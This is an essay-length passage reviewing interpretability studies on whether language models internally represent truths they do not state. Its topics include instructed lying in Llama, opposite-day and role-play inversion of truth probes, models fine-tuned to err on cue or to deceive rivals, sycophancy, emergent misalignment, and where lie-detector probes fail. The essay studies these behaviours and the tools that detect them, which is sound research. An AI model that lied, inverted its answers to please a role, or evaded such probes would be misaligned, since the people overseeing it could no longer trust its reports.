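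This result suggests that a correct answer survives inside a misled model, but two details weaken that evidence. The same series with correct answers had a similar effect, so the odd format may have hurt UnifiedQA more than the false content did. The probe's stability also depended on which part of the model it was applied to. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the question, and a decoder, which writes the answer. The probe's accuracy remained stable on the encoder's activations, but on the decoder's it fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent, nearly as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers.

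### False examples

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) used false examples that did mislead models. They gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, such as sorting news stories by topic, with the labels systematically swapped. As the number of false examples grew, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, chose the swapped label more and more often. It was copying the pattern, because a model that was only confused would have spread its errors over all the wrong labels.

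Measured with the logit lens, accuracy was similar for true and false examples in the early layers and then diverged at a "critical layer". In GPT-J this came between layers 13 and 14 for nearly every task. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised the model's average accuracy under false examples from 37.4 to 47.7 per cent. Much of the harm came from late attention heads that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and copy them. Removing five such heads closed 38.9 per cent of the accuracy gap between true and false examples.

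Halawi and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conjecture that the model knows the right answer and says the wrong one. With correct examples, the shortened GPT-J scored 64.0 per cent, so by layer 16 the false examples had already caused about 16 points of the eventual 28-point drop in accuracy. The late layers do override a tendency towards the right answer, but the false examples had considerably weakened that tendency by then.

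### Instructions to lie

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, gave LLaMA-2-70b-chat true-or-false statements so easy that a model a tenth of its size could judge them confidently. Accuracy reached at least 95 per cent with honest prompts and often fell below 5 per cent with the best lying prompts. A model that no longer distinguished true statements from false ones would score around 50 per cent, so to score below 5 per cent it has to work out the correct answer and reverse it.

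Campbell and colleagues trained probes on the outputs of attention heads under either an honest or a lying prompt, then applied them under the other. In the early and middle layers, many probes kept working, some with 90 per cent accuracy. After about layer 23 of 80, the accuracy of many probes fell, in some cases to 10 per cent, and the directions learned under the two prompts pointed opposite ways. The researchers suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates the estimate around layers 19 to 23. A patching experiment supports this explanation. When they copied the attention outputs of those five layers from an honest run into a lying one, correct answers rose from 2 to 63 per cent. Copying the outputs of just 46 selected heads raised correct answers to 83 per cent on statements about science.

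Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, found a comparable shift in Llama 3.1 8B, sharpest around layers 10 to 15 of 32. Probes could predict the instructed answer under both honest and dishonest prompts, and the researchers take this as a sign that the factual signal survives until later layers reverse it. That inference is shaky, because a model instructed to lie should always answer with the opposite of the truth. Reversing the output of a probe that predicts the instructed answer would therefore give the truth, so the probe's success can't show whether the activations represent the truth or the instructed answer.

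Even on the most favourable reading, these models are more like an obedient liar than like Mira, because an instruction to call true statements false is no reason to think them false. The truth representation that survives in the early layers could be an unspoken belief, but the model has not rejected anything.

### Errors on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built the error into the models' weights. They fine-tuned eight models on twelve tasks to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was Bob. One such mistake was to accept a sum if its first digit was one too high. Another was to treat the largest city in a region as its capital, though the models learned that one poorly.

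A probe trained only on Alice's prompts could have learned to predict either the correct answer or the answer the model was about to give. Testing it on Bob's prompts distinguishes the two. In the middle layers, the probes mostly predicted the correct answer while the model gave Bob's. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between a probe that predicts Bob's answers and one that predicts the correct answers. On questions harder than any in its training set, it recovered about three-quarters of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.53 for predicting Bob's answers and a ceiling of 0.87. In later layers, some probes predicted Bob's answers instead.

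This is the clearest of the early results, but the experiment's design made it more likely. The same fine-tuning taught each model the right answers for Alice and the wrong ones for Bob, so the model had to keep both available and switch between them. A model that learns mistakes in other ways may not retain the correct answer.

Together, the early experiments suggested looking for the truth representation in the middle layers of the network and for the answer in the layers near the end.

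### A factuality score for both answers

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a truth direction through whole conversations, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They completed each yes-or-no question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and read the activation at that word to see how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not have given. They trained their probe on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

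Let φ(q, a) be the probe's score when answer a follows question q, with higher scores meaning "factual". Let a⁺ be the factual answer and a⁻ the other one. The *margin* over a set of questions is

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)].

It is positive when factual answers score higher overall and negative when they score lower. Here is an invented example with two questions, "Are you a god?" and "Can you see a person's chakras?" (chakras are centres of spiritual energy in some Indian traditions). The factual answer to both is "No".

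| | Score of "No" | Score of "Yes" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| God, before the conversation | 2.0 | −3.0 | 5.0 |
| Chakras, before the conversation | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| God, after the conversation | −1.0 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Chakras, after the conversation | −2.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The margin falls from 5.0 + 2.0 = 7.0 to −2.5 − 0.5 = −3.0. In the last row, both answers score as non-factual, but the false one scores higher. A negative margin therefore means that the probe ranks the false answer above the true one, not that it scores every false answer as factual.

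### Opposite day

In the first test, a user says it is opposite day and asks the model to give the reverse of every real answer. The script then gives two examples, and in one the model says that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent, and the margin turned negative. A direction for ethical answers flipped in the same way. The team repeated this test on Qwen3 14B, a model from another company, and got similar but noisier results.

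Posttraining encourages a model to answer truthfully, so in an ordinary conversation the true answer is also the expected one, and a probe may track either. On opposite day the expected answer is the false one, and this probe evidently tracked the expected answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore don't conclude that Gemma's belief about the sun had changed.

They therefore trained a new probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, always labelled with the real facts, so it had to separate true from false answers whether or not the model was speaking in reverse. They found a direction that did this, so the truth remains decodable when the model is told to invert its answers, which agrees with the early experiments.

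### Conversations that invert the better probe

They then replayed two long conversations. In one, taken from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model holds forth on the power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Along the new direction, general facts kept roughly their old margin in both. For questions about the topic of the conversation, the margin turned negative. Gemma's own answers changed in step:

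| Correct answers | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of model it is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

Using "correct" in the third row is debatable because it requires counting a model's denial that it has conscious experiences as fact. The chakras conversation mostly avoids this problem, and its effect was larger.

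The inversion appeared in the first layers where the probe worked, roughly a third of the way through the network, and persisted in later ones. So the advice to look in the middle layers doesn't help, because there was no earlier layer where the probe worked and the factual answer still scored higher. It could matter that Campbell's team read activations before the model answered, whereas Lampinen's team read them at the answer itself.

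Gemma had not written either conversation, but the result was much the same when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. They also scripted an argument between two copies of a model, one insisting that it was conscious and the other denying it. The margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each part in turn. In another test, they added a final exchange to the chakras conversation in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin on chakras moved partway back towards the facts but did not become positive.

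Fiction had a much weaker effect. After a story about a civilisation living inside the sun, which the model had supposedly written at the user's request, the margins hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model that shared Gemma's name changed them somewhat more, but far less than the conversation about consciousness did. The large changes occurred when the model's own character had been making the claims, and having false claims in the context was not enough to produce them.

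The evidence from other models is more limited than the opposite-day result suggests. Gemma 3 12B showed a weaker inversion and the 4B model almost none. This may mean that larger models adapt more, but three sizes from one family can't establish a trend. The team couldn't use Qwen3 14B in the longer tests because it already answered the consciousness questions at chance. On Gemma, the method of Burns and colleagues, which needs no labels, did worse than the team's own probe. After a long conversation, it often scored below chance even on general facts.

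Lampinen and colleagues read the activations after the answer, so they couldn't test whether the inverted direction influences what Gemma says. They did find a second direction, read just before the answer, that pushes Gemma towards "Yes" in an empty context. The same push made "No" more likely after the chakras conversation, but still made "Yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation.

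### Which truth directions carry over

The opposite-day probe and its replacement were both reasonable truth probes on ordinary questions, and their results diverged only under an unusual prompt. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that we should expect this because models have many truth directions, some of which work for every kind of statement and others for only one kind.

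Working mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within a fiction, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on one kind generally worked on the other four, but the probes failed on two kinds of lie. The first was sycophantic lying, in which the model gave up its original answer when a user with a science degree backed another. Factual probes could barely distinguish these cases from ones in which the model kept its answer, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

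This bears on the previous section's question about user opinions. If the model represented a sycophantic answer as false in the same way as "water boils at 20°C", a factual probe should have detected it. So either the model doesn't represent the answer as false, or it does so along a different direction from the one for ordinary falsehoods. Posttraining appears to widen the gap between sycophantic answers and ordinary falsehoods. Factual probes detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the pretrained version of the same model, compared with 0.62 in the chat version.

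For the second kind of lie, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user would then expect falsehoods, Ying and colleagues counted a true statement as the lie. A probe trained on these examples scored 0.28 on ordinary truths, well below chance. That score makes sense if the probe had mostly learned to recognise literal truth with the labels reversed.

A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, and they conclude that there is a general truth direction that the narrower probes had missed. But it can't be a direction for literal truth, because their labels require the probe to rank "Paris is in France" as honest in an ordinary setting and as dishonest when the user has asked for lies. The probe detects something closer to whether a statement is the right one to make under the circumstances.

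### A changed perception

Mira's case requires the lines to keep looking unequal after she has judged them equal. The probe detected nothing comparable in the chakras conversation. Factual answers scored higher at the start, but false ones scored higher along the same direction by the end, and Gemma gave the false answers. The only state anyone measured therefore fails the third of the five conditions, that the state survives the judgement. A closer human parallel is a person whose perception has changed, like the few students in Asch's experiment who said that the majority's lines had looked right to them.

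The altered-representation reading fits this well. The change is also local, as changes of mind usually are. For example, someone persuaded by a friend that chakras are real still knows that sound can't travel through a vacuum.

The scripted argument doesn't fit the comparison with intuitions so well. A person who argues both sides of a question in debating practice keeps track of what her side maintains, and that changes when she switches sides, but the facts look the same to her. Lampinen and colleagues likewise regard the inversion as a sign that the model is playing a part, not that its beliefs have changed.

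### Right for the role, or true?

On their interpretation, the probe may be tracking what is right within the role. If so, we can't tell from the inversion whether Gemma also has a separate representation of what is actually true. A reader of the Sherlock Holmes stories can correctly say that Holmes lives in Baker Street and still know that he never existed.

The way the researchers trained their better probe allows for this possibility. On opposite day, the model's character still believes that the Earth is smaller than the sun and only says the reverse. So what was true and what the character would believe matched in all the training examples, and first differed in the role-play. Some of the questions also contain the word "you", as in "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience). If "you" now refers to a character who is conscious, "Yes" is the right answer,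 and the model need not have changed how it represents any fact about the world.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly this kind of overlap can mislead researchers. In a simple game, a prompt sets a secret bit to 0 or 1, and the model must report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the required answer are always the same with allies, so a probe trained on allies alone could learn either one. They are always opposite with rivals, so if the probe's AUROC for the truth there is t, its AUROC for the required answer is 1 − t. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned in training to deceive every rival, t was 0.006. A probe trained on allies and rivals together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score did not mean that the model had stopped representing the truth.

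The prompt in this game explicitly includes the bit, so the second probe may have found only a leftover copy of the input. The chakras conversation contains no such statement of the factual answers. Jayabahu's result therefore shows that an inverted probe is compatible with the model still representing the truth, but it doesn't make this likely in Gemma's case.

Role-play itself provides more direct evidence. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models, including Gemma 3 27B, answer as flat-earthers, medieval physicians and thirteen other characters who deny established facts. They then tested eight existing probes on a true and a false answer to the same question, both under the same character's prompt, and many of the probes failed to identify the true one. To find out why, they built further tests, one of which gives a character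 a private false belief, such as 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to voice it. Every existing probe they tested failed at least one of the tests.

They then trained their own probe on elementary facts, adding examples in which the answer conflicts with the instructions. It separated true from false answers under the characters' prompts better than any of the other probes. So in the same model that Lampinen's team studied, a direction for plain truth can persist when the model plays a character with false beliefs. But a one-line prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" is a much lighter intervention than a long conversation in which the model's character has argued that it is a god. Applying this probe to the chakras conversation would test the reply directly.

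### Does the surviving truth do anything?

Even if the probe did find the factual answer there, the inclination view of seemings would also require the state it found to draw the model towards that answer. Ying and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it would. In Llama 3.1 8B, pushing activations along most of the directions specific to one kind of truth made the model favour correct answers more, but pushing along the general direction made it favour them less. The directions that hold across the most contexts may therefore not be the ones that shape answers. However, the effects were small, and the general direction in this test mixed information about facts with information about sycophancy.

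In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and measured how its truth probe scored claims that those figures accepted but we reject, such as Darwin's belief in a luminiferous aether. On a scale where the average falsehood scores 0 and the average truth scores 1, training the model on 300 in-character answers raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. Prompting alone also left their scores close to those of other falsehoods on the same topics. These results differ sharply from the inversion in Gemma, perhaps because of the model, the length of the conversation, or the fact that claims about the aether are not about "you".

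The researchers then presented such a claim as the model's own statement and asked whether it was sure, given that many experts disagreed. The models trained in character stood by the old errors 14 per cent of the time, but by claims that are true both then and now 65 per cent of the time. Since the challenge was the same for both, simple deference can't explain the gap. The models often withdrew the claim while still speaking as Darwin or another character. They were somewhat more likely to stand by claims with higher probe scores, with an average correlation of 0.21. This correlation is weak, but it is what one would expect if a representation of the claim as false still influenced the models' answers despite the role.

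Heavier training had a different effect. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested models with *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, makes a model malicious in general. In the Llama version, falsehoods that deny or excuse historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the same scale. The model defended the false claims in their test 56 per cent of the time and reasoned from them in later questions 82 per cent of the time. A model playing a character who says false things can give the same answer as a model whose representation of the world has changed, and the researchers needed a challenge and a follow-up question to distinguish them.

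## Does the probe find a verdict the model holds?

Models also make mistakes when nobody has misled them. Suppose a researcher asks only "What is the capital of Australia?", the model answers "Sydney", and a probe's score favours Canberra. The prompt gives the model no opinion to agree with and no character to play, so the model has no obvious reason to hide or override the right answer. It may have reached the verdict that the capital is Canberra and failed to express it, or it may never have reached that verdict, and the probe put it together from separate pieces of information in the activations.

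### Hidden knowledge

In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) concluded from errors of this kind that models encode information about the truth of what they write. Their linear classifier read the activations at the exact tokens of an answer, such as "Sydney" within a longer sentence, and detected errors better than earlier methods. It generalised only between tasks that require similar skills, which suggests that models encode several truth signals rather than one. As with users' mistaken opinions, a signal that "Sydney" is the wrong answer for Australia's capital need not include the right answer, "Canberra".

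Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set a harder test. They asked whether a score computed from a model's activations ranks the correct answers to a question above the wrong ones, and whether it does so better than any score computed from the output probabilities. For a single question, they define

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs).

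If the correct answer is Canberra and the wrong ones are Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Perth, there are four pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Suppose the model would write "Sydney" with a probability of 55 per cent, "Canberra" with 20 per cent and each of the others with less. Canberra then has the higher probability in three of the four pairs, so K = 0.75. If a probe gives Canberra its highest score, Canberra scores higher in all four pairs and K = 1. When the internal score has the higher average K over many questions, Gekhman and colleagues call the difference hidden knowledge.

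They tested this on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B with about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, whose answers are hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, had a language model grade them, and added the true answer if it was missing. They computed three scores from the model's output: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions, most of which the model could answer.

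The probe had a higher K than the best output score in all 12 combinations of model and question type, by 40 per cent on average (for example, 0.7 against 0.5). The gap was 57 per cent in Gemma but only 14 per cent in Llama. On 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one although the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. The share was still 7.2 per cent when counting only questions where the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1 per cent.

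Luck could explain some of these cases. All 1,000 answers were wrong on 56 per cent of the questions, so the probe picked out the true answer on about one in six of those. A random ranking would do as well if there were only five wrong candidates. With 50 wrong candidates it would succeed about one time in 50, and 1,000 samples on a hard question are likely to include many different answers. The probe also can't have succeeded just by ranking the model's more probable answers higher, because the model almost never gives the true answer to these questions.

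### Recognising an answer and producing one

A student who can't name Australia's capital may still pick it out of a list. Gekhman and colleagues' result is similar, because their probe reads the activation for "Canberra" only after they have written "Canberra" into the model's input. They compare the model's failure to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. But a person in that state is aware of searching for something, and this experiment gives no evidence that the true answer is active in any form while the model writes a wrong one. The model responds differently to the true answer when that answer appears in its input, which is closer to Mira's standing belief that the lines are equal than to the way they look to her.

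One of their real examples also shows that a perfect K can require very little. The question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma usually answered "BMW".

| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
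| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe scores the correct answer above the wrong one in all eight pairs. But its highest score is 0.465, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would reject all six candidates, including both correct ones. It also scores "Volvo" only 0.015 above "BMW Group". K depends only on the order of the scores, so it can reach 1 even when the evidence for each correct answer is weak. Gekhman and colleagues call such cases perfect knowledge, which is too strong. The stated answers aren't much of a verdict either, since Gemma would call "BMW Group" and "Volvo Buses" true with equal confidence.

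### Two answers in one activation

Experiments on arithmetic give better evidence that the correct answer can be present in a model's activations when it makes a mistake. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B additions such as 327 + 471 and read its activations at the equals sign, just before it answered. They trained some probes to predict the first digit of the model's answer and others to predict the first digit of the true sum. In the last layers, the best probes of both kinds were right more than 90 per cent of the time.

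The model got half of these questions wrong. A probe that is right on 90 per cent of all the questions can miss at most 20 per cent of the model's errors. So each kind of probe succeeded on at least 80 per cent of those errors, and both succeeded together on at least 60 per cent. In those cases, the probes can recover two digits from the same position: the one the model is about to write and the one it should write.

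But the probe might be adding the numbers itself, just as a powerful probe could work out the Othello board from the list of moves. Sun and colleagues reasoned that such a probe should succeed as soon as both numbers are available. At layer 5 of 26, probes could already recover the digits of the two numbers with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy, but they could not accurately recover the first digit of the sum until much deeper layers, so the model must have done some computation in between.

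This argument is good but not decisive. Reading two numbers separately is easier than adding them, so the middle layers might only put the numbers into a form that a small probe can add. Sun and colleagues conclude only that the probes refine "partial, noisy information" about the result. Suppose the activations for 327 + 471 indicate a total between 780 and 810, and the model writes a number that starts with 8. A probe trained on the answers to many such sums learns to separate totals in the 700s from totals in the 800s, and it outputs 7, which is correct because the total is 798. The probe used information the model computed, even though the model never determined that the total was 798.

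The researchers also asked the model to redo steps in word problems that a probe had flagged as wrong. This corrected up to 11 per cent of the wrong steps and made none of the correct ones wrong. If the model had usually worked out the right number and merely written the wrong one, a second attempt would probably have helped more often.

### A firm verdict or a slight lean

In 2009, researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain, and found that activity in parts of the brain predicted the emotional scenes. They had tested so many parts without correcting for the number of tests that some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

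A probe's success is evidence that the model holds a verdict only to the extent that it rules out other explanations. For factual errors, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital, the main alternative is that the activations encode doubt about "Sydney" without favouring Canberra, like the unease of people who answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem.

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this by taking into account how confident the model and the probe were when they disagreed. They distinguished three patterns:

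- *Confabulation*: the model confidently gives a wrong answer and the probe is close to undecided.
- *Deception*: both are confident, and the probe is right. Liu and colleagues stress that the word implies nothing about the model's intentions.
- *Heterogeneity*: the probe does better on some questions and the model's own answers do better on others.

An overridden intuition or a hidden belief would have to show up as "deception", because that is the only category in which the probe gives a confident verdict against the model's answer. The study looked for such cases in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two weak models by later standards. It used yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science questions (SciQ) and factual claims (CREAK), all with two possible answers.

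| Accuracy, per cent | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL's own answers | 61.8 | 76.1 | 51.1 |
| Probe on GPT-2 XL | 62.9 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT-J's own answers | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| Probe on GPT-J | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |

The probes did better on every dataset, but confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ and SciQ and common only on CREAK, where the models' own answers were little better than chance and the probes also made many errors. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per dataset and think a better one would have changed the CREAK results considerably.

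They attribute much of the probes' success to calibration. When a well-calibrated probe gives its answers a probability of 70 per cent, it is right about 70 per cent of the time. GPT-J's probes came close to this on all three sets, while the model's own answers did so only on SciQ. To see how calibration can raise accuracy, suppose the model and the probe disagree on 200 questions, with the model always 95 per cent confident and the probe only 55 per cent. If the probe is well calibrated, it is right on 110 of them and the model on the other 90. The probe gets 20 more questions right than the model, even though it only slightly favours its answer on each one.

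The output also contained information that the probe missed. When Liu and colleagues took a weighted average of the probe's and the output's probabilities, accuracy on SciQ for GPT-J rose to 90.5 per cent, higher than either achieved alone. So the output is not simply a distorted copy of a real opinion that the probe reads.

### What the output already reveals

If the activations registered only doubt, they would mostly repeat what a careful observer could tell from the output. A probability of 55 per cent on "Sydney", for example, already shows that the model is unsure. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) measured this overlap using probes that predict how badly a model will do at guessing the next token of a text. In GPT-2, the probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the actual errors. The correlation fell by 44 per cent, to 0.289,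 after Carmichael controlled for the probability of the model's top choice and the overall size of the activation. The average reduction across 14 models was 60.3 per cent.

A model's error on the next token often has little to do with truth, and Carmichael makes no claim about truth. The remaining signal also helped catch some errors on question-answering tasks. A probe that Carmichael trained on Wikipedia text, when allowed to flag a fifth of the answers, caught about one in eight of the confident errors that the model's confidence had missed. But the signal was present in only some models; Llama's 1B version had it, while the 3B and 8B versions did not.

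Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, did study factual errors, and they used a stronger baseline. They trained a predictor on everything an observer could get without reading activations: the answer and its wording, the token probabilities, the model's consistency over repeated attempts, and the prompt. Then they measured how much adding the activations improved the predictions.

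In one task, two models had to name entries in catalogues of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer was wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. Adding activations raised the AUROC for predicting errors by about 0.004. This is weak evidence about what the activations contain, because for Qwen2.5 7B the identifier alone already predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.98, which left almost no room for improvement. Multiple-choice questions left more room, and activations added 0.029 for Qwen and 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B when Llama's baseline included the full text of its response. These gains are real but small. Most of what the probe detects is also in the output, so the two usually indicate similar levels of doubt about the answer, whereas a dissociation requires them to differ.

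A probe can also predict errors from features of the question. For example, a small model will probably struggle to say who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested whether a probe learns more than such features. The probe used the activations of Qwen3-1.7B just before its first word to predict whether the answer would be correct. On 784 questions, it was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline, which used the question's wording, subject and expected difficulty but no activations. On obscure questions, it was 2.5 points less accurate. Kazei points out that even a small positive margin may be an artefact, because the probe's figure is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of only four. As in the salmon problem, more comparisons give more chances of a good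 result by luck.

Llama 3.2 3B was an exception. On two standard sets of questions, its activations added 21 to 25 points to what could be predicted from the prompt alone, and much of the probe's success carried over from one set to another. Kazei notes that Meta's posttraining for Llama 3 included training it to decline questions it tended to answer confidently and wrongly. This training might have strengthened a signal for "I don't know this", which helps predict errors but doesn't contain an answer.

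Kazei's steering experiments on Qwen fit this interpretation. Pushing the model's activations along a direction that separates refusals from invented answers made it begin a refusal in most cases where it had invented an answer, though only about a third went on to be proper refusals. Pushing the other way replaced most refusals with invented answers and left correct answers intact. The direction affects whether the model attempts an answer but doesn't supply the answer itself.

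### Reading one model to predict another

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe detects what a model has worked out or just what is obvious about the question. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether another model would answer correctly. If Llama's activations predict Qwen's mistakes as well as Qwen's own activations do, the probe on Qwen has not found anything specific to Qwen.

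In tests on three models of 7 to 9 billion weights, another model's activations predicted whether a model would answer correctly about as well as its own activations did. This held for mathematics in all three models and for factual questions in two. However, the models succeeded and failed together on about 80 per cent of the factual questions and 75 per cent of the mathematical ones, so a probe that detects Llama's own difficulties will also predict Qwen's well. To remove this confound, Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

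On these questions, a model's own activations predicted its success better in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5 per cent. The advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, as it would if the model were retrieving facts from memory. In mathematics there was still no advantage. This doesn't contradict the arithmetic result, because Sun and colleagues read the activations when the model was about to write the sum, while Ashuach and colleagues read them at the end of the question, before the model had started on problems that can take many steps.

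So a model's activations contain information about its own factual errors that an outsider can't easily reconstruct. But that information could just be whether retrieval succeeded, which is again compatible with the model having no second answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* supports this by dividing false answers into two kinds. When a model retrieves the wrong piece of knowledge, its hidden states largely overlap with those behind correct answers, and standard detectors miss the error. Other errors form a separate cluster that detectors find easily. "Sydney" would presumably be an error of the first kind, since a model has plenty of knowledge connecting Sydney to Australia. If so, a probe is least likely to detect the most tempting wrong answers.

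These results count against probes that predict success from the question. They count less against the ranking test of Gekhman and colleagues, since a question's difficulty can't explain why one answer to it scores above another. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast in models that apply their layers repeatedly. When the baseline included the question's difficulty, activations from early in the reasoning added little to predictions across questions, but they could still separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Evidence for hidden knowledge should therefore come from comparing answers to the same question.

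### An advantage that comes from the labels

A probe is trained on labelled answers, but the model's output usually isn't. When the probe is more accurate than the output, this training may explain the difference, so the result doesn't show that the model holds a correct verdict it fails to state. Similarly, an untrained employee who does worse than a trained one isn't necessarily hiding what she knows.

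Liu and colleagues let the model's output learn from labels too, by fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on correct answers. The fine-tuned model's answers were more accurate than the probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, but the probe was still 1.7 points more accurate on BoolQ. GPT-2 XL had been close to chance on CREAK before fine-tuning, so its large improvement there suggests that much of the probe's lead on that dataset came from training. Fine-tuning may have taught the model some new facts, but a probe can also learn things from its labels that were not in the model.

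The opposite remedy is to train the probe on very few labels and measure the output as favourably as possible. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, built mean-difference directions from 50 labelled questions and compared them with the outputs of 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion weights. They scored the outputs in two ways. *Cloze* scoring measures the probability the model assigns to the text of each option. In *lettered* scoring, the model sees all the options and picks a letter.

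Three of Armstrong and colleagues' four benchmarks test ordinary knowledge, giving 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The directions beat cloze scoring in 34 of these, so a researcher who used only cloze scoring would have concluded that there was hidden knowledge in almost all of them. But the directions scored 3.4 to 26.0 points below the best lettered score in all 36, and with 200 labelled questions they were still 8.2 to 12.8 points behind. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that on these questions the direction imperfectly reads out the answer the model has already selected.

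Cloze scoring probably does badly because the right answer's probability can be split among several wordings, as in Azaria and Mitchell's example. Having the model answer with the letter of a multiple-choice option avoids this problem.

It is less clear how far this undermines Gekhman and colleagues' findings. Their third output score, the probability of "True", also avoids the problem of wording. It was the best of the three in every setting and is the main reason Llama's gap was only 14 per cent. But it is calculated for one candidate at a time, and in the Volvo example it could not separate "BMW Group" from "Volvo Buses". Gekhman and colleagues did not show the model a few candidates side by side and ask it to choose. If Gemma picked "Volvo Buses" from such a list, that would suggest it has trouble producing the answer unaided but can easily state it when shown the options. The probe would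 then agree with Gemma's answer to that question.

### Popular misconceptions

Armstrong and colleagues got a very different result on their fourth benchmark, TruthfulQA, which asks about things that people commonly get wrong. Genadi and colleagues also used this benchmark. The direction beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. This is what an overridden seeming would look like without pressure from a user, with the model repeating what people tend to say while its activations still mark the true answer as true.

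The result is less dramatic because a direction that Armstrong and colleagues computed from the answers without the questions kept 96 per cent of the accuracy. Readers can often assess TruthfulQA's answers on their own, such as a claim about what happens to someone who swallows a watermelon seed. A signal that works without the question could therefore reflect the truth of the answer, but it could also reflect its style, if true answers tend to be more cautious. Style can't be the whole explanation, because the same direction also separated true from false statements that were not answers to questions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore attribute most of the advantage to a genuine truth component in the text of the answer.

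But this component may not stay separate from the model's stated answers. The advantage disappeared in Qwen2.5-14B, one of the largest models they tested, and they infer that the outputs of larger models come to match the internal signal. The Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, persists when the viewer becomes better informed. If the gap between a model's truth signal and its answers on popular misconceptions closes as models grow, it is more like the gap in a beginner who can spot a false statement when she reads it but can't yet avoid making one. Results from twelve models with fewer than 15 billion weights can't establish this trend for much larger ones.

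The direction for TruthfulQA was also nearly at right angles to the directions for the other three benchmarks, which were similar to one another. The TruthfulQA signal mostly follows whether a sentence is true, while the signal from the other three mostly follows the model's choice of answer. A probe trained on either would pass as a truth probe in its own setting, but only the TruthfulQA signal is a serious candidate for a seeming that the answer has overridden.

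### Validity and plausibility

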